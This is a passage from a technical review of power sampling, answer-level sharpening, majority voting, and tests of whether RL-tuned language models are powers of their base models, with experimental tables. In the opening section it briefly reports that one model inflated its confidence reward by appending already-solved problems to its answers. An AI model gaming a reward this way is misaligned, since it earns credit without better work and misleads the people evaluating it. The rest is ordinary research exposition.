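The exponent now depends on response length. At β = 1/3, it is 1.3 for a 10-token response and 1.005 for a 600-token one, instead of 4 for both. Tomihari and Sato say they used the average in all their experiments. If this includes their GRPO training, it may be one reason the training barely changed accuracy. However, GRPO also rescales the rewards, which changes the effective strength of the penalty.

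Length normalisation also rewards adding predictable text. If a 600-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.077, adding 600 tokens of repetition at −0.001 each raises the average to −0.039 without improving the solution. Zhao and colleagues' model increased its confidence reward in much this way when it began to append solved problems to its answers. In Zenn and Geiping's tests, beam search was the only method with length normalisation. It produced much longer texts than the other methods, and these were often less accurate than cooled samples.

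Stahlberg and Byrne's minimum length avoids this problem. If a program excludes texts below the minimum without changing the other probabilities, the target is still a power of p over the remaining texts. But the target is still biased towards short texts, so the minimum has to be close to the length a good answer needs, which may not be known in advance.

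## Should one sharpen the reasoning trace or the answer?

Most of the benchmarks in these experiments grade only the final answer, and a model can reach the same answer in many ways. Two solutions to an algebra problem may have no sentence in common and still end in the same number. Powering whole texts makes these solutions compete with each other. The alternative is to add up the probabilities of all the reasoning traces that end in the same answer, and only then raise the total to the power α:

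m(answer)^α / sum over all answers of m(answer)^α, where m(answer) = sum of p(trace) over all traces that end in that answer

*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) notes that majority voting and pass@k depend only on each answer's total probability, summed over all the traces that reach it, and that there are far too many traces to compute this sum exactly.

### One trace against three

If A1 in the earlier four-sequence model ends in a wrong answer, and B1, B2 and B3 are three different routes to the right one, then the wrong answer has a single trace with probability 0.4 and the right answer has three traces with probability 0.2 each. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) use the same numbers in *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* to show how the two targets can favor different answers.

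| Chance of the right answer | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powering traces | 60.0% | 42.9% | 15.8% |
| Powering answers | 60.0% | 69.2% | 83.5% |

At α = 2, the wrong answer has a weight of 0.16 whether one sharpens traces or answers. The right answer has a weight of 0.12 when sharpening traces and 0.36 when sharpening answers, the same weights that token B had under the power distribution and per-token cooling, respectively. Answer-level sharpening adds up the probabilities of texts that end in the same answer before applying the power, much as per-token cooling does for texts that begin the same way.

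The two weights differ by a factor with the same form as the continuation factor:

weight of an answer when powering traces = m(answer)^α × sum of p(trace | answer)^α

The second term shrinks as an answer's probability spreads over more traces, and this can outweigh a large lead in total probability. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.9, spread evenly over 19 traces, and the wrong answer has a single trace with probability 0.1. At α = 4, powering the traces returns the wrong answer 51% of the time, while powering the answers returns it about once in 6,600 draws.

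Which target is better depends on the case. If A1 were the right answer in the first example, powering the traces would raise accuracy, but powering the answers would lower it from 40% to 30.8% at α = 2.

### Majority voting as the limit

As α grows, answer-level sharpening returns the answer with the highest total probability. Self-consistency estimates that answer by sampling many traces and returning the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced this "sample-and-marginalize" method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%.

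A vote over finitely many samples only approximates the limit. In the example, a vote among 32 samples is right 87% of the time, the same accuracy as answer-level sharpening at α ≈ 4.7.

Adding more votes can lower accuracy. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites research in which accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. This can happen when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the rest. On average, a single sample is right 67.5% of the time, and a majority vote among three is right 69.9%. With unlimited samples, the vote is always right on the first half and always wrong on the second, so accuracy falls to 50%.

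### Sampling answers at a finite α

For a whole-number α, a simple way to sample from the answer-level target is to run the model α times independently, return the answer if all the runs agree, and start again if they don't. This works because the chance that all α runs give a particular answer is m(answer)^α. In the example with α = 2, both runs are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, so matching pairs are right 69.2% of the time. The method is hopeless for code because two runs almost never produce the same program word for word.

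Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, avoid waiting for a match by writing one answer from many traces at once:

1. The model writes the reasoning for several traces and stops each one before its final answer. The program sorts them into groups of α.
2. For each possible next token of the answer, the program multiplies the probabilities that it has after each piece of reasoning in a group. It adds up these products over the groups and normalises.
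3. It draws a token, adds it to the shared answer, and gives more weight to groups that made the answer so far more likely. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the answer ends.

If the pieces of reasoning in a group lead to different answers, the product is small for every token, so the group gets little weight. This down-weighting requires several groups, because normalising a single group cancels it. In the example, one group of two would be right 60% of the time, the same as the base model. One large group behaves more like a majority vote.

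Like cooling, the method doesn't account for how the choice of a token affects the rest of the answer. To test whether this matters, Arzhantsev and colleagues added an SMC correction with eight drafts and compared the resulting LiveCodeBench programs with the uncorrected ones. They found no difference in logic on the 62 problems where both versions produced code.

The experiments used three post-trained Qwen3 reasoning models with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Majority voting used 32 samples, and the answer-level method used 32 traces in eight groups of four, so α = 4. The table gives accuracy in percent. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with stricter tests.

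| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | 80.6 | 72.2 | 22.7 |
| power-sampled (MCMC) | 76.2 | 71.3 | 23.4 |
| majority vote | 92.0 | 75.6 | 22.9 |
| answer-level | 90.4 | 76.2 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 70.9 | 84.3 | 26.6 |
| power-sampled (MCMC) | 69.4 | 89.0 | 30.3 |
| majority vote | 84.8 | 88.4 | 27.4 |
| answer-level | 84.2 | 91.5 | 30.9 |
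| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 84.5 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| majority vote | 93.2 | 85.4 | 30.9 |
| answer-level | 92.8 | 86.0 | 34.9 |

On mathematics, voting was slightly better than the answer-level method. On code, the answer-level method was ahead, by 0.6 to 3.1 points on HumanEval+ and 3.5 to 4.0 on LiveCodeBench. Power sampling was behind it everywhere and much slower. For Qwen3-4B on HumanEval+, it took 115 minutes per problem, compared with 3. It has no scores for Qwen3-8B because it took over four hours per prompt. (A second table in the paper gives 64.8% instead of 69.4% for power-sampled Qwen3-4B on MATH500.)

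Some of the gain over ordinary sampling probably comes from the token limit. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500 was 29.2% with a limit of 2,048 tokens, 45.1% with 4,096 and 70.9% with 8,192, so many of its errors came from reaching the limit before finishing an answer. With 32 traces, a few are likely to finish within the limit.

### More correct traces, worse votes

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) argue in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that voting over power samples can backfire, because powering may raise the total probability of correct traces while reducing the right answer's lead over the most probable wrong answer.

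Suppose two traces with probability 0.2 each reach the right answer, one with probability 0.3 reaches a wrong answer, and 30 garbled traces with probability 0.01 each reach a different wrong answer. Sharpening the traces with α = 2 almost eliminates the garbled ones. The right answer rises from 40% to 46.2%, but the most likely wrong answer rises from 30% to 52.0%. A single sample is therefore more likely to be right than before, but a majority vote over many samples now picks the wrong answer.

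In the case that Yang and colleagues present as representative, setting α = 4 raised the typical probability of a correct trace from 0.433 to 0.464 but lowered the right answer's typical lead from 0.132 to −0.072.

They tested three post-trained models on BigCodeBench (programming), LiveAoPSBench (competition mathematics) and PHYSICS (university physics). For each question, they drew eight ordinary samples and compared three ways of voting on those same eight. The first gave every sample an equal vote. The second weighted each sample by p(trace)³, which corresponds to α = 4 because the samples already come from p. The third used SoftSat, their proposed repair. For code, where answers rarely match, they used ModeX, which picks a typical response by measuring the similarity between whole texts. Scores are in percent.

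| Benchmark and model | One sample | Equal votes | Power-weighted | SoftSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| BigCodeBench, Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
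| PHYSICS, Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| PHYSICS, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| PHYSICS, Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

Power weighting did worse than equal votes in seven of the nine cases, by up to 18.5 points. It still beat a single sample in seven of the nine, so likelihood was usually somewhat useful, though less so than agreement between samples.

These experiments don't test votes among real power samples. If one trace's log-probability is 5 higher than another's, its weight is about 3 million times as large. Long traces often differ by more, so the weighted vote is almost the same as Best-of-8. Yang and colleagues prove that weighting gives the same winner as fresh power samples when the number of samples is unlimited and no trace's weight can be too extreme, but these experiments use only eight samples. Yang and colleagues also found that one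 SMC run with weighted drafts agreed with a vote over eight runs on 99.55% of 1,118 questions. But those drafts came from a power sampler, not from ordinary sampling, and the questions were easy enough for both methods to get 91% right.

In *Score × Decoder*, Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested the same score with two methods on MATH500, using the base version of Qwen3-1.7B. Power-weighted voting over 100 samples failed badly because single samples dominated the vote, but MCMC raised single-sample accuracy from 48.8% to 54.0%. Wang, Wei and colleagues reported a similar result for weighted votes in the original self-consistency paper. When they weighted each vote by the probability of its whole text, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K was 59.9%, compared with 74.4% for equal votes.

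### The proposed repair

SoftSat weights each of a question's samples by its likelihood rank, regardless of how far apart the likelihoods are. The weight rises with rank and levels off for the top quarter. As a result, no sample can dominate the vote, and the same setting has a similar effect on every question.

SoftSat's weights are so even that it stays close to equal voting. Under the published settings, eight samples with different likelihoods get between 0.75 and about 1.15 votes each, so the weighting changes the result mostly when the vote is tied or nearly tied. SoftSat's scores differ from those of equal voting by −1.0 to +1.5 points. It avoids the harm from power weighting, but there is little evidence that it improves on equal voting.

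Other ways of weighting votes have not done better. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested seven confidence-based methods on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat plain majority voting after correcting for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### Sharpening both

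Wang, Deng and colleagues sharpen the reasoning with exponents of 1.001 to 1.25 and the answers with larger exponents of 1.5 to 8. An SMC sampler draws 16 reasoning traces from the sharpened distribution, and the model writes 32 candidate answers from them. The program then scores every candidate against all 16 traces and chooses one using the sharpened totals.

This method had the highest average accuracy in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. But a breakdown for Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME problems suggests that sharpening the reasoning contributed little:

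| Exponent for reasoning | Exponent for answers | Accuracy | At least one of 32 candidates right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66.5% | 82.8% |
| 1.005 | 1 | 71.8% | 78.3% |
| 1 | 4 | 76.9% | 82.8% |
| 1.005 | 4 | 74.6% | 78.3% |

Sharpening the answers alone did best. Adding the reasoning exponent lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is only about one and a half problems. A variant that runs the sampler in eight separate groups recovered the loss but did no better than sharpening the answers alone.

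The score in the first row is also well above the 55.6% from ordinary decoding on these problems. The method reserves room for a final answer and makes the model give one when its reasoning runs too long, so a large part of the headline gain needs no sharpening.

Sharpening the reasoning more strongly is not always harmful. On HumanEval, Wang, Deng and colleagues replaced SMC with a much more compute-intensive MCMC sampler and raised the reasoning exponent to as high as 4. With an answer exponent of 4, Qwen3-4B's accuracy stayed between 95% and 97% throughout. Accuracy had little room to improve on this benchmark, but a large drop was possible.

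### Which target suits which task

When a question has a short answer that a program can compare, and only that answer matters, sharpening the answer makes more sense. This fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, which Bahuguna found was the case for two small models on most GPQA questions. Wrong answers may also agree more often when models reason at length. Althoubi switched Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode on and off and found that two wrong answers to the same MATH500 question matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning also reduced the number of questions the model mostly got wrong, so voting still removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in both modes.

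If the reasoning itself has to be good, as in a proof, one shouldn't sharpen by counting final answers, because a faulty derivation that ends in the right number counts as much as a sound one. Sharpening whole traces at least acts on the text that the reader will check, although a likely proof can also be wrong.

For code, it is harder to decide what counts as the answer. Arzhantsev and colleagues' target sums over the reasoning, so different plans can support the same program, but it still treats two programs as different answers if they differ only in variable names. Powering therefore favours programs that can be written in few ways, which is the same problem that arises with traces. CodeT, a method from 2023, instead runs the programs on generated tests and groups them by their results. This is closer to what a user cares about, but it requires useful tests.

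An essay or a story usually has no separate answer, so if the model writes the text directly, sharpening the trace and sharpening the answer are the same. If the model reasons first, one can sum over the reasoning that leads to each text, but the probability of an idea is still split among its different wordings. Grouping texts by meaning would avoid this, but someone would first have to decide which differences in wording matter.

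## How can one tell whether a tuned model is a power of its base?

Samplers sharpen a base model on purpose. Testing whether post-training also does this requires comparing the probabilities that the base and tuned models give to the same texts. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of a response y to some prompt, and q(y) the tuned model's. The claim that tuning only sharpens can mean three things, which differ in strength.

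The weakest claim is that the tuned model writes only what the base model could also write. Only a response to which the base model gives a probability of exactly zero would refute this, so the claim is nearly trivial unless one limits it to a practical number of attempts. Even that version is hard to refute, because a base model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of almost 0.3%.

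A stronger claim is that if the base model gives y a higher probability than z, the tuned model doesn't reverse that order. A single reversed pair refutes this.

The strongest claim is that the tuned model is a power of its base, with q(y) proportional to p(y)^α for one α above 1. Such a power keeps responses in the same order of probability, so a pair whose order is reversed refutes this claim too. The claim can also fail when the order is the same, if different pairs of responses require different exponents.

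### Comparing log-odds

As in the MCMC acceptance rule, the power distribution's normaliser cancels from the ratio of two responses' probabilities. In logarithms, this leaves

log(q(y) / q(z)) = α × log(p(y) / p(z))

Suppose the base model gives three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3.

| Responses compared | Base log-odds | Tuned log-odds | Implied α |
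|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.693 | 1.609 | 2.32 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.386 | 0.511 | 0.37 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.693 | −1.099 | −1.58 |

With α = 2.32, the third response would have a tuned probability of 0.02 instead of 0.3. No single power fits, because the first two rows imply different exponents, 2.32 and 0.37. The last row also shows a change in order that no positive exponent can produce, since the tuned model gives response 3 a higher probability than response 2. If the third response had a tuned probability of 0.09, the order would hold, but the first two rows would imply exponents of 2.32 and 1.24, so the tuned model still would not be a power of its base.

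One can plot the tuned model's log q(y) against the base model's log p(y) for many responses to one prompt. If q is a power of p, the points fall on a straight line with slope α. No trained network will fit exactly, so it is useful to measure how much of the variation the line explains and to identify the responses that lie far from it.

The same plot can separate sharpening from the effect of a reward. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) considers tuned models of the form

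q(y) proportional to p(y)^α × exp(r(y) / β)

If the reward r is 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, the points lie on two parallel lines with slope α, and the line for correct responses is higher by 1/β. Ordinary RLVR with a penalty for leaving the base model has its optimum at α = 1. Two correct responses then keep the odds they had under the base model, so in theory this kind of training doesn't sharpen in the strict sense. The three responses above would fit α = 2.32 and β = 0.37 if only the third were correct, but that proves nothing, because some α and β will always fit three responses whose rewards differ in this way.

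### What can go wrong

The test needs the log-probability of the whole response, including the end marker. Dividing by length can give the wrong exponent. Suppose a 10-token response has a log-probability of −5 under the base model and −2 under the tuned one, and a 100-token response has −10 and −12. The log-odds between the two responses are 5 under the base model and 10 under the tuned one, so α = 2. The per-token log-probabilities differ by 0.4 and 0.08, which would imply an exponent of 0.2.

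Each additional token tends to lower a response's total log-probability under both models, so responses of very different lengths can fall near a line even if the models otherwise disagree. Repeating the fit on responses of similar length shows whether length alone produced the line.

One should draw responses from both models and score every response under both. Suppose q is exactly proportional to p² except for one response, which the base model gives 30% of the time and the tuned model gives once in a million. Samples from the tuned model alone would almost certainly miss this exception and all lie on the line. Samples from the base model alone would miss responses that were rare before training made them common. The scoring should use temperature 1 and exclude no tokens, even though most experiments generate their samples with other settings.

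Each prompt has its own normaliser, so pooling prompts also requires subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of log-probabilities before fitting a common line. A weaker claim than a single power is that the exponent may differ between prompts. Testing it requires at least three responses per prompt, because some positive exponent fits any two responses that both models rank in the same order.

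Even a separate exponent for each prompt may not be enough to reproduce a tuned model from its base. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compares each of twelve models with two versions fine-tuned to produce outputs with the right probabilities. For ten of the twelve, both tuned versions did better than the original, even when the original was run at the best of seven temperatures for each prompt, chosen after the results were known. This rules out token-level temperature as the explanation in those ten cases, but it doesn't rule out a power of the distribution over whole sequences.

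### The test on single tokens

One can also compare the models one token at a time, by giving both the same prefix and looking at their logits. These are the scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities, and they equal the log-probabilities plus a constant that is the same for every token. If training only cooled each token, then for every candidate a

tuned logit of a = α × base logit of a + constant

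Under a power of the whole sequence, the continuation factor C(a) adds a term:

tuned logit of a = α × base logit of a + log C(a) + constant

In the earlier four-sequence example, the base model starts with A 40% of the time and with B 60%, so the log-odds of A against B are −0.405. The power distribution at α = 2 starts with A 57.1% of the time, so the log-odds are +0.288. Someone who assumed token-level cooling would calculate an exponent of −0.71 and conclude that the order had reversed, although the tuned model is exactly the square of its base. The continuation term accounts for the difference: 2 × (−0.405) + log 3 = 0.288.

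Failing the token test therefore rules out cooling but not a power distribution. Testing for a power distribution this way requires estimating log C(a) for each candidate token, and these estimates are noisy because they come from rollouts. The last token of a response needs no such estimate, because the two formulas agree there.

A quick version of the test is to check whether the tuned model and its base have the same top token at each position, because lowering the temperature never changes the top token. The models that Zhang and colleagues compared have different top tokens at about 4% of positions.

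Token cooling can be reversed, which gives another test. If a model's tokens have been cooled by an exponent α, sampling it at temperature α restores the original. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RLVR-trained Qwen2.5-7B until its average entropy roughly matched that of the base model at temperature 0.6. On one competition benchmark, this took a temperature of 0.9. If training had cooled every token by the same exponent, the two models would then have had the same pass@k. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Yue and colleagues were testing whether lower entropy explained the loss of coverage, but their result is also evidence against uniform cooling. It provides little evidence for or against a sequence-level power, because reheating each token does not undo one.

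### A direct fit in chess

A limited search found no published study that fits a tuned model's log-probabilities for whole text responses against those of its base. The closest is a chess study by Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained small language models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces made of chess moves, then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. Chess makes the comparison easier because each position has a short list of legal moves.

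Shen and colleagues estimated each move's probability by averaging over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle. They then centred the log-probabilities and fitted a line predicting the reinforcement-learning model's values from the fine-tuned model's, both for all positions together and for each position separately. The overall slope increased during training, so the model sharpened on average. But the line explained only a moderate share of the variation, and the slopes differed substantially between positions. They conclude that a uniform change of temperature does not explain the trained model well.

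This is good evidence against a single exponent on the moves, but the comparison starts from a fine-tuned model, so it doesn't cover all of the training after pretraining. It also adds up the traces that lead to each move, so it tests answer-level sharpening. If the trained model were a power of whole traces, a move's probability would also depend on how widely it was spread across traces, and the points could miss the line for that reason alone. Noise from using only 128 traces would scatter them further.

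### What pass@k can and cannot show

Most of the debate rests on less direct evidence. Yue and colleagues compared base models with RLVR-trained versions across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. In one controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 others and on MATH500. The table gives the results in percent.

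| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Single answers kept improving while coverage on the Omni-MATH test problems fell by 5.2 points. The drop depended partly on the algorithm. Three of the six algorithms tested matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on these problems.

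They also compared which problems the models solved. On AIME 2024, another trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 of the 30 problems, all of them among the 23 that the base model solved. On part of LiveCodeBench, a trained model solved 20 problems, 19 of which were among the 23 solved by the instruction-tuned model it started from. To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems. For 24 of 25, the base model had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once.

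Later work questions how general the crossing is. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, points out that pass@k values at neighbouring k are computed from the same answers, so separate error bars cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang tested nine public RLVR models with a method that requires the tuned model to beat its base significantly at a small k and trail it significantly at a larger one. Only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after correction for multiple tests. Four of the nine models came from Yue and colleagues' study, and the curves for all four visibly cross. However, the test can miss real crossings, and Yang estimates that in one case the data had only a 14% chance of confirming one.

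The limit on answer length also matters, because an answer that is cut off scores zero. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an unconfirmed one at 16,000 and a confirmed one at 32,000. On 1,060 new problems with the longest limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their starting models by about 2 points at k = 128, and two 7-billion-parameter models showed no confirmed loss. Some crossings are real. When Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four variants of GRPO, all four tuned models fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096.

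The result can also depend on the sampling temperature and on the checkpoint where reinforcement learning starts. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares Qwen3-4B with a version that had further reinforcement learning, on AIME 2025. At a single temperature, Qwen3-4B stayed slightly behind no matter how many answers it gave. When its attempts covered several temperatures, each model left three problems unsolved. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas the usual order, with fine-tuning on solutions first, produced the pattern called sharpening.

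Some people still treat a single crossing of the pass@k curves as decisive. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes "RL sharpens. It does not expand" from a roughly three-dollar experiment on Qwen3-14B, in which training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64.

A crossing of the pass@k curves doesn't show that a tuned model is a power of its base, because pass@k depends only on the total probability of correct answers to each problem. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training changes this to 50% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 25%, while pass@100 falls from almost 100% to 50%. The curves cross, but this could happen whether the tuned model kept the base model's ranking of responses or learned a new method that works on only one problem. Shuffling the probabilities among the correct responses to a problem also leaves pass@k unchanged.

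A tuned model can also be a power of its base even if their pass@k curves show no crossing. In the earlier logic-puzzle example, the base model finds the solution about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, while a sample from its power distribution at α = 2 almost always contains it. A tuned model that matched this power distribution would beat its base at every practical k. Pass@k can show how many attempts a model needs, which bears on the practical version of the reach claim, but it cannot test whether the tuned model preserves the base's order or is a power of the base.

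Two problems that a base model solves equally often can have very different success rates under a power of that model, because powering whole responses favours answers that the model reaches in few ways. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. The first has one correct response and 90 equally likely wrong ones, while the second has ten equally likely correct responses and one wrong one. At α = 4, the success rate rises to 99.1% on the first problem and falls to less than one in a million on the second. Yang found a similar split in two AIME problems that a starting model solved equally often, 14 times in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one 105 times and the other not once. He concludes that a problem's success rate before training does not determine its success rate afterwards, which refutes a common simple picture of sharpening, but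 such a split does not rule out a power.

### Likely under the base model

Yue and colleagues also measured likelihood directly. For each of two AIME problems, they sampled 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained one, then calculated the base model's perplexity on all of them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means the text is predictable. The perplexities of the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own.

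One would expect this from sharpening, and it counts against the view that training produced reasoning foreign to the base model. But it is weak evidence that the tuned model is a power of its base. The sample is tiny, the measure divides by length, and the trained responses were sampled from the trained model, so the comparison leaves out what that model stopped writing. Even a response with low perplexity may be one the base model is very unlikely to write. A 1,000-token text with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹.

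### Rank bias in GRPO

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied which correct responses GRPO makes more likely. They took a model already fine-tuned on proofs and trained it to write proofs in Lean, where a program checks every step, so a wrong proof cannot earn a reward by luck. Training covered 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. On 200 other theorems, the trained model had a higher success rate than the starting model when given up to 16 attempts per theorem, but a lower one when given large numbers of attempts, up to 512.

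He, Fried and Welleck then returned to the proofs sampled for the first 800 training problems and ranked the proofs in each group of 32 by their probability under the starting model. For each rank, they counted how often a correct proof had become more likely after training. The most likely correct proofs had often gained probability, but the least likely ones almost never had. They call this pattern rank bias.

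A power with α above 1 would produce much the same pattern. It multiplies each response's probability by p(y)^(α−1) / S, where S is the normaliser, so responses above some threshold gain probability and all others lose it. But the count records only whether each correct proof's probability rose. If three correct proofs went from 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 to 0.25, 0.35 and 0.02, they would fit the pattern even though the first two had changed order, which a power with α above 1 cannot cause. He, Fried and Welleck calculated the probabilities that a direct fit needs, but switched to ranks because the ratios between trained and starting probabilities varied too much, with extreme outliers. This suggests that a fit on real text would be difficult.

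They attribute the bias to how the optimiser works, because the GRPO objective does not favour likely proofs. The bias also depends on the training recipe. In one variant, they cut the reward for the most likely proof in a group by a quarter if it was correct, with smaller cuts for less likely proofs, and made two updates per batch instead of one. They also strengthened the penalty for leaving the starting model, though the stronger penalty alone did not remove the bias. With these changes the pattern reversed, and unlikely correct proofs gained most often, which is hard to reconcile with any power above 1. In a larger run with this recipe, the model proved 88.8% of the held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the starting model.

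## What does post-training change that no power of the base could?

A power of the base model uses only the model's own probabilities, whereas RLVR also uses a check on the answer. Suppose the base model gives a correct trace probability 0.05, one wrong trace 0.40, and other wrong traces the remaining 0.55. A reward that multiplies the weight of correct traces by 20, which corresponds to β ≈ 1/3 in the formula p(y) × exp(r(y)/β), raises the correct trace's probability to 51% after normalising, compared with 21% for the first wrong trace. Any power above 1 instead widens that wrong trace's lead over the correct one, from 8 to 1 to 64 to 1 at α = 2.

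### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

After power sampling failed to reproduce GRPO's gain on AIME, Zhang and colleagues looked for the changes that account for it. In their main test, Qwen3-4B-Base and its GRPO-trained version are given the same prefix at every step. If their most likely next tokens differ, the program adds the GRPO model's token. Otherwise it samples from the base model at temperature 0.6. The GRPO model supplies about 4% of the tokens.

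The table gives percentages for the 120 AIME problems, with 16 answers to each.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | Share of GRPO's pass@1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 | 0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 | 35 |
| The same, with the base model's top token wherever the two disagree | 14.74 | 36.67 | 51 |
| GRPO model's token wherever the two disagree | 18.44 | 43.33 | 90.5 |
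| GRPO model | 19.32 | 40.00 | 100 |

All 1,920 answers written with the GRPO model's tokens begin with "Alright", that model's usual first word. Forcing only this first word on the base model recovers 35% of the gain. That share is uncertain, because forcing "Alright, I" recovers only 17%, and the base model's own score varied by about two points between runs. The later replacements add another 5.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6).

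Each replacement removes a random draw and also uses a token other than the base model's top token. The third row separates these effects. Using the base model's top token at the same positions adds only 1.5 points over the forced opening alone, so most of the benefit after the opening comes from tokens that the base model ranks lower.

The 90.5% is less surprising than it looks, because if the base model also took its top token wherever the two models agree, the result would be the GRPO model's greedy output, token for token. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, tested almost exactly this on four pairs of models and report that it matched the trained model's accuracy on every pair, as expected. The small number of disagreements is more informative. In their tests, training changed the top token at 1% to 4% of positions, and the new token was on average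 about the base model's second choice. According to their abstract, the new token was always among the base model's top five, but their table lists exceptions, at most about one token in 800.

In *Sparse but Critical*, Haoming Meng, Kexin Huang and colleagues (2026) capped the number of token replacements to see how accuracy builds up. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained using GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger upward updates and drops the penalty for leaving the starting model. On AIME 2024, replacing about 38 tokens in each base-model answer with tokens from the GRPO version raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the GRPO version's own level. Reaching the DAPO version's 44% took about 280 of its tokens. In the other direction, putting 29 base-model tokens into each of the GRPO version's answers lowered its accuracy to the base model's. Accuracy changed gradually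 in both directions, so no single token was decisive.

*Sparse but Critical* concludes that training mostly selects among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. At positions where the base and trained distributions clearly differed, over 80% of the DAPO version's top tokens were among the base model's three most likely tokens, and only about 5% had a base probability below 0.01. But the GRPO version had almost no such unlikely tokens and improved much less, so they may matter despite being rare.

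### Why few changes need not be small

Each replacement token becomes part of the prefix, so it can affect everything the base model writes afterwards. Answers with Zhang and colleagues' replacements averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248 and close to the GRPO model's 6,504, although the base model wrote 96% of the tokens in them.

Small differences at single tokens also multiply. An answer contained about 250 replacements. If the base model gave its own top token probability 0.5 and the GRPO model's token 0.3 at each one, each replacement would make the text 0.6 times as likely under the base model. If nothing else changed, 250 replacements would make it about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ times as likely.

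One AIME problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The solutions form two families, with 51 and 67 pairs, but both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. In 16 attempts, the base model never gave this answer, and it gave 118 twice. In one answer with replacements, the program had just added 51 and 67 when the two models disagreed. The base model's top token would have started a new heading, while the GRPO model's was "Wait". The text that followed, most of it written by the base model, checked for overlap and reached 117. With replacements, 10 of 16 attempts were correct, compared with 15 of 16 for the GRPO model alone.

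Adding "Wait" more often doesn't have the same effect as post-training. The GRPO model writes it about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but a fixed rule that inserted it after formulas lowered accuracy to 4.48%. Another rule inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. The base model's uncertainty predicts fairly well where the two models will differ, but not which token to use there.

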